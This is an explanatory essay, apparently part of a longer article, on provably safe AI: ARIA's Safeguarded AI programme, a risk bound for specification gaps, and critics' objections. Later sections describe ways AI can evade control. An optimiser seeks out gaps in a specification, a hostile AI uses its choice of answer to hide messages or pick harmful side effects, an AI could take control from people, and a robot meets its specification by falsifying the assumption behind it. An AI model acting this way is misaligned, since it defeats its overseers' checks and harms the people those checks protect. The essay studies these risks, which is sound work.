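Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that compares the world model with what is happening. If demand rose by 80 MW in five minutes, the model's limit of 50 MW would be wrong, and the monitor would hand control to the backup. The earlier certificates would no longer be reliable, because they depended on the same limit. In their self-driving car example, the researchers therefore give the backup its own world model with weaker assumptions. A grid's backup might have a proof that covers changes of up to 200 MW, whereas Ariane 5's backup unit relied on the same assumptions as its main unit.

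### How ARIA's programme has changed

The main public effort to build all this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The Next Web (2024) reported its launch in April 2024. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, designed the programme and was its first director.

Dalrymple's original plan was for a "gatekeeper". AI would help experts write world models and safety specifications, people would audit every change, and AI would then train controllers and search for proofs about them. He hoped to show that such a system could outperform existing methods in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid.

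He also had a political aim. Using a simplified game-theory model, he argued that rival powers could have reason to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. For that to hold, the approach would have to make the world safe from rogue AI within about 15 years and deliver more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime.

Work on applications began with nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a related project to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Grid operators have not adopted the project's AI method because it lacks safety guarantees.

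In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million machine-learning track, which would have adapted leading AI models to this kind of work. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without a special effort. ARIA moved the money to open-source tools that any AI could use to write and check proofs.

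ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as grids and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA explains on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. It says progress disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published the revised plan in a second version of *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The plan still includes controllers with monitors and backups, but as a later step.

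Ammann also writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. The programme therefore funds tools that help people express what they want and find hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how to combine the preferences of everyone a system affects.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the same month, argues for starting with cybersecurity. An attacker on a network can only send bits, so engineers can in principle describe everything an attacker might do. If they also specify how a program may behave and prove that it never does anything else, the attacker has nothing to exploit. This approach doesn't cover attacks that trick employees, exploit wrong settings, compromise suppliers or measure physical signals. But cybersecurity needs a much simpler world model than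 a power grid does, because it involves no weather and few people.

The main obstacle has been the amount of work verification takes. ARIA notes that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years, and expects AI to reduce that work. It cites the vericoding benchmark, in which language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the specifications in the language Dafny, but only 27% of those in Lean.

The call also warns that a proof may not be enough, because the specification may be incomplete, the description of the attacker may omit real attack methods, or the trusted computing base may include false assumptions. Teams therefore work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a system, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

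By late November 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme's page describes the projects' aims but gives no results for them yet. It reports progress by one of the earlier application teams, led by the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The programme ends in late 2027.

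## Whether the gap between specification and intent defeats provable safety

Supporters and critics of provable safety agree that a proof about an AI system depends on a specification and a world model that the proof cannot show to be right. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), which is about overseeing AI agents, treats such limits as the conditions under which formal evidence means anything, rather than as weaknesses. The two sides disagree about how much risk remains outside the proof, and whether an AI that can search for gaps would make that risk much larger than it is with ordinary software.

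### The argument in three premises

The case for provable safety, as Dalrymple and colleagues frame it, comes down to three premises:

1. If the safety specification holds in the world, no unacceptable harm occurs.
2. The world model is sound, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen.
3. The proof shows that the specification holds in the model.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that the specification holds in the world, and premise 1 then rules out unacceptable harm. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Past failures give reasons to doubt each of them:

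| What went wrong | Examples | Premise in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The specification lacked a property | Balancer, WPA2, IronFleet | 1 |
| An assumption about the surroundings was false | Lufthansa 2904, Ariane 5, the 737 MAX | 2 |
| The model left out real behaviour | Spectre, SSH, timing in seL4 | 2, and often 1 |
| Unproved code had a bug | Verdi's snapshots, CoCon's web interface | 2 |
| The checker was faulty, or nobody ran the proof | Lean's kernel bugs, libcrux's false lemma | 3 |

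Ordinary bugs count against premise 2 because an AI's world model has to describe the machinery that carries out the AI's actions. If the machinery has a bug that the model doesn't describe, the model is unsound. Hardware matters for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips they run on.

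Premises 1 and 2 can also fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification. If the specification omits some harm, the modellers have no reason to include what leads to it. This is roughly what happened with WPA2. The 2005 analysis had no rule against reinstalling a key, and its model left out the repeated messages that could cause a reinstallation. A monitor that compares the world with the model might miss such a harm too, because the model contains no prediction about it.

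### How much risk remains

In practice, each premise is only probably true. The argument then gives an upper limit on the chance of harm, which has three parts:

- **p** is the limit the verifier has proved on the chance that the AI violates the specification, assuming the model is right.
- **w** is the chance that the model is wrong. (It also has to include the chance of a faulty proof checker.)
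- **n** is the chance of harm that the specification does not name, which can occur even while the specification holds.

Suppose harm occurs. If the specification held, this is the kind of harm that n covers. If the AI violated the specification, then either the model was wrong, which w covers, or the model was right and this was one of the rare violations that the proof allows for, which p covers. There are no other possibilities. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

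chance of harm ≤ p + w + n

Take p as one in a million, w as one in a thousand and n as one in a hundred. The limit is

0.000001 + 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011001

or about 1.1%, and n accounts for 91% of it. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would lower the total by less than a hundredth of one per cent of its value. Halving n would lower it by 45%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured w or n for a real AI system. But there are general reasons to expect p to be the smallest. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied scientific estimates of very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. A calculation gives the chance of disaster only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is

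P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the experts' argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. The chance of a flawed argument followed by a catastrophe is then one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Ord and colleagues think even this may be optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals do. A machine-checked proof should contain far fewer calculation errors than a biomedical paper, but the checker does not detect or correct a bad model.

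Their formula also shows that p + w + n can overstate the risk. The sum treats every error in the model as harmful, though most may not be. If only one in a thousand errors led to harm, the model would contribute one in a million to the risk. This reduction does not apply to n, which already counts only harm.

The proof can still be very valuable. Suppose that without it, the AI would have a 10% chance of violating the specification. The limit would then be 11% (10% for violations plus 1% for n), and the proof would reduce it to a tenth of that. But the proof can't reduce the limit below n. Dalrymple and colleagues' allowance for errors in the world model corresponds to w, but their formula has no term for n.

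Progress in AI has so far helped most with proving that software meets its specification. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. This makes proofs easier to produce and more common, but it doesn't directly affect whether the specification matches what people intended.

### What the critics object to

In a long critique of provable safety, Andrew Dickson mostly attacks premise 2. He argues that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, and that nobody can represent the relevant parts of the physical world in symbols accurately enough. One of his examples is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the on-board software would not fail because of its own bugs. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk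 of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80%.

Dickson's hardest example is a DNA synthesiser that would refuse any sequence without a proof of safety, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. He believes the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to people is to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed data about a real body to start from. Even with a proof, a customer would have to check that their machine was the one it described.

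Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticises the guaranteed safe AI framework, though he likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test whether their code has the properties they want. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he describes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. He sees a substantial gap between each level and the next. He says of the framework that "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. He supports using AI to write verified software, as one method among several.

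Nora Ammann, who helped write the framework and now directs ARIA's programme, has replied to both. Her main answer on world models is that they have to be sound, which is easier than being precise. For example, one can show that a virus can't infect people without predicting how often a patient will cough. In her sketch, a verifier would compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. Because this check is a sound overapproximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann says even this is beyond present abilities.

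Her sketch answers the claim that only a simulated body would do. But it replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter human cells", and a sequence that meets that specification could still encode a toxin or a virus that kills crops. Dickson himself mentions DNA that somebody inserts into human cells with a gene-editing tool. Ammann's narrower specification makes w much smaller by making n larger. The same is true of the more modest machine that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. It looks far more achievable, but the guarantee doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

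### Specifying only what to avoid

Ammann also replies that nobody has to formalise everything people value. It is enough to specify, for a particular setting, which states the system must not enter, and to state separately what it should achieve.

Balancer's proved properties specified what to prevent, namely counterfeit shares. Certora (2025) says its review aimed to prove "key economic and safety properties", so the team was not careless about what to exclude. The pools never entered a forbidden state, but attackers still emptied them. Whoever writes a specification like this has to think of every outcome to forbid, even though that list is shorter than a full account of what people want.

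The A320's lock on its ground spoilers shows a different difficulty. The lock also enforced a rule about what to avoid, that the spoilers must not open in flight, but in Warsaw the danger was that they stayed shut. A second rule, that they must not stay shut on the runway, would not have been enough, because for nine seconds the computer couldn't determine which rule applied. The designers had to decide which mistake was worse, and that decision depends on how people value the outcomes, a judgment the short list was meant to avoid.

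Supporters can expand the list to forbid anything that might be dangerous. The AI may then be unable to do anything, and at least one supporter considers this the approach's most likely way to fail. A milder form of the problem has already appeared with AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carry out transactions for customers. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agents completing their tasks safely.

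The reply works best where the forbidden behavior is narrowly defined and people agree that it should be forbidden. One example is the proof that iFACTS has no run-time errors, though this does not show that the system is safe in every respect.

### Proving that the system can recover

A second reply is that the verifier can certify that the backup controller could still recover, which is often easier than proving the AI's own behaviour safe.

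Balancer protected some money by pausing its newer pools, but a backup would have had very little time to save the pools that the attackers emptied. According to the security firm BlockSec, an attacker could profit from a pool through a single batch of swaps. Balancer settled each batch as a whole, so a backup that stepped in afterwards would have been too late to save the money. A verifier would have had to reject the batch in advance, which it would have done only if its definition of a safe state included the value of depositors' shares. That was one of the two properties missing from the original specification.

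Once an eavesdropper has read a message or calculated a private key, no controller can make the information secret again. For Wi-Fi and Infineon's chips, proving that the system can always recover would therefore mean proving that it never leaks secrets, which is the original problem. The method suits a power grid much better because engineers largely agree on what a working grid is and can often restore one.

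Hatfield-Dodds has objected that anyone who really had a guarantee would not need a monitor. But the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor that detects when the model is wrong reduces w. Ammann also describes monitoring as an extra layer of defence. Monitoring reduces n only if somebody has thought to watch for an outcome that the specification leaves out.

### Finding the holes first

Ammann expects AI to help people find gaps before deployment, for example by producing surprising cases that a draft specification allows. AI already does this on a small scale, as when AI provers exposed faulty statements in Google DeepMind's collection of open problems.

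AI is less reliable at writing specifications from plain language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that such translations are usually well-formed but often change the original's meaning, so a proof based on one can give false assurance. An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft. In ARIA's revised plan, Ammann concedes that the benefit people can get from AI's help still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, even though the programme aims not to trust it blindly.

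The search for gaps also has to be nearly complete, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a specification has 20 gaps, and reviewers have an independent 90% chance of finding each. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and on average they miss two. But reviewers have the advantage of being able to search first and close the gaps they find.

People with very different interests can at least examine the same explicit specification and object to it. Ammann argues that this is an improvement on AI systems whose training includes written principles, because nobody can say exactly how those principles affect the systems' behaviour.

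The history of WPA2 suggests that we should not expect too much from reviewing specifications. The properties that researchers proved in 2005 were public for twelve years before anyone discovered KRACK. Reviewers of Balancer found the fault years before the attack but did not recognise how serious it was. Trail of Bits has since concluded that requiring rounding to favour the exchange no longer catches every case, and it recommends documenting and testing a system's required properties much more thoroughly. Auditors in 2022 could have read the specification carefully and still lacked the right standard to compare it with.

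Explicit specifications helped researchers prove that IronFleet's specification allowed duplicate requests, and helped others show that the Wi-Fi standard's list of properties did not rule out KRACK. Nobody can check a specification this way if it exists only in a trained network. But the IronFleet researchers had a clear expectation to compare the text with, and the Wi-Fi researchers already had an attack. Ammann accepts that explicitness alone does not close the gap between specification and intent.

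### Whether other methods do better

Ammann's last reply is that nearly every approach to AI safety has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue this, on the grounds that most approaches need some formal statement of what the AI should optimise. Training on human feedback rewards what people approve of, which may differ from what they want. Testing works only if the testers recognise a bad result. The 737 MAX went through test flights, expert review and official certification, but no specification prevented MCAS from acting repeatedly on one bad sensor.

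This is a good argument for using proof as one method among others. It does not support Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim that proof is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI. If n is 1%, the proof guarantees only that the AI obeys the specification in the model. Tegmark and Omohundro write of "human-specified requirements", and in every case where a specification lacked a property, people had specified too little.

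The gap also varies by method. A human programmer fills in what a weak specification leaves unstated. A language model trained on human writing has also picked up many unstated expectations, though unreliably and in a form nobody can inspect. A search for any output that the verifier accepts uses none of these expectations. A formal specification used alone may therefore leave a larger gap than a trained model's rough approximation of what people want.

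This weakens one of the framework's selling points, that its guarantee does not depend on how developers built the AI. That is true of p but not of n, because whether the AI does something harmful that the specification permits depends on what the AI tends to do. Better training could lower n while a proof lowers p, so doing both is more useful than substituting one for the other.

There is also good evidence that proof makes some properties hold reliably, and that people who later find they need another property can often prove it too. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. When researchers learned what was missing from WPA2, they could add it and prove the repaired protocol secure. Ammann reports that in HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers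 on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

### When the AI does the searching

Repairs of this kind come after somebody has found the gap, and so far researchers or thieves have found it. In April 2026, an attacker took $292 million in cryptocurrency from the service KelpDAO. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) reports that the program holding the money "did exactly what it was designed to do". It released the tokens because a single outside signer had approved a message, and the attacker had compromised that signer. The system's code on the blockchain had no known bug, but the attacker had found a false domain assumption. Runtime Verification sells formal verification and presents the case as a reason to model such assumptions formally.

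A capable AI might find such gaps without wanting to cause harm. Suppose a specification for running a warehouse permits an enormous number of work plans, and one in a million of them would hurt somebody in a way the specification doesn't mention. A program that picked a permitted plan at random would cause harm one time in a million. An AI that examines 3 million random plans to find the cheapest has about a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of finding at least one harmful plan. If the harmful plans are cheaper, perhaps because they skip a precaution that nobody wrote down, the AI will probably choose one.

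In this example the specification is the same, but n rises from one in a million to nearly one, because an optimiser can seek out a flaw in a specification. The disasters that Ord and colleagues discuss don't work this way. An asteroid does not become more likely to hit the Earth because somebody's calculation has a flaw.

The framework requires that an AI be able to satisfy the safety specification completely, but this only partly addresses the gap between specification and intent. The AI normally has another goal, such as low cost, and can keep optimizing for it in any way the specification allows.

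The comparison with ordinary software understates the problem in two other ways. IronFleet's gap was harmless because the code was fixed and did more than its specification required. When an AI chooses a new action every few minutes, a gap in its specification has many more chances to cause harm. The AI can also change its surroundings, as the robot in the maze did when it met its specification by making the assumption false.

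In other respects, the comparison is too pessimistic. The thieves wanted the money, but an AI need not want anything its users would object to. Designers can also restrict what the AI may choose. Ammann suggests proving that a solution is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If the specification permitted 1,024 answers, the choice could convey 10 bits, and a hostile AI might use that freedom to hide a message or to select the answer with the worst side effects.

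Requiring a specification to allow only one correct answer is a strong condition. The repaired sorting specification meets it for plain numbers, but specifications for a bridge design or a grid schedule usually allow several. One critic therefore asked what share of economically valuable work could meet the condition. Ammann suggests relaxing it by limiting how much information the AI's choice of answer may contain. That would leave the AI less room to choose a harmful answer, but even a unique answer can be harmful if the specification is wrong.

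Dalrymple and colleagues make a more general argument for optimism. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it can do only if the world is predictable enough to model. If so, people should be able to build an adequate world model too. But a verifier has to account for more than an attacker does. Balancer's attackers had to predict one sequence of swaps correctly, while a verifier has to cover every sequence. To make that manageable, Certora had simplified some of the arithmetic that the attackers exploited. An AI could likewise know enough to carry out one harmful plan even if nobody can soundly model the whole world.

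Ammann also limits her proposal to AI that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles, since no existing world model would include them. Spectre suggests that the problem could arise with less capable AI, since the attack exploited parts of the chip that designers understood well but whose timing the instruction set did not specify.

Whether people can learn from such a failure depends on how much damage it does. After WPA2 and Balancer failed, others could still repair the specification and write a new proof. That would probably be good enough for an AI in charge of a warehouse. But if an AI could take control away from people, the first serious gap might leave them unable to repair the specification. Certifying an AI for short periods limits how long a known problem lasts, but does not reveal unknown ones.

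### Which systems have good specifications

How large n is also depends on the kind of system. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which hostile aliens will spare humanity only if it produces a fully verified version of the compiler GCC within a year. That would be absurdly expensive, but people know how to do it because a verified C compiler already exists. A verified web browser would be much harder, because nobody has a precise account of what a browser is supposed to do, and Galois doubts that anyone could write a coherent one with today's methods.

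Galois finds that the most useful formal specifications tend to have five characteristics:

- They use fairly simple mathematics.
- People or tools can reason about the system by means of them.
- There is a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings.
- Designers and users agree that the system should match them.
- They stay much the same when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that interpret structured data) and microkernels such as seL4 do well on these tests, and are also the main successes of formal verification. But even a good specification for such a system can leave out something important, as the wiped PIN and seL4's timing channels show.

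Balancer looked like a good candidate for provable safety because an exchange runs on simple arithmetic, but one of its assumptions stopped being true as the software changed. The programmers' early comment about rounding was reasonable until the developers added pools with exchange rates. MCAS had the same problem when Boeing extended it to low speeds but kept the safety analysis it had done for high speeds.

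Galois's example of a bad candidate is the PDF document format, which has a well-maintained standard and works on a billion devices. Many real files break the standard, but users blame the reading software when a file won't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, each in a different way. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the format, but could not tell whether most of the files in a large collection were good or bad. The resulting specification described neither what existing readers do nor what people think they should do.

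A general-purpose AI assistant is far more like a browser or a PDF reader than a compiler. Its users agree less on what it should do, the system to be specified includes whatever people do with its answers, and it changes every few months. Ammann similarly thinks provable safety suits power grids, supply chains and other fields with solid scientific models. She thinks it doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open, or problems that depend on what individual people do. She hopes that many narrow guarantees could together cover a great deal, beginning with critical software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, predicts that verification will secure substantial portions of the vulnerable components in the computers used to train and run AI, but won't remove every risk.

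Galois predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify all the compilers and microkernels and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." It suggests looking for kinds of specification that are useful even though they are incomplete, as ordinary tests are.

A mechanical lock should be easier to specify than any of these. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that by the end of 2026, nobody would have a lock design with a formal proof that it can't be picked and at least three working copies. If somebody does, the supporter wins provided that experts try to pick the lock and fail by the end of 2027. While the two sides were settling the terms, others pointed out that the proof would need a definition of "pick". That definition might have to cover a device that opens the lock without damage by a method no locksmith has thought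 of, but presumably not a robot arm that takes the key from the owner's pocket. The two sides agreed to leave disputes to a human arbiter.
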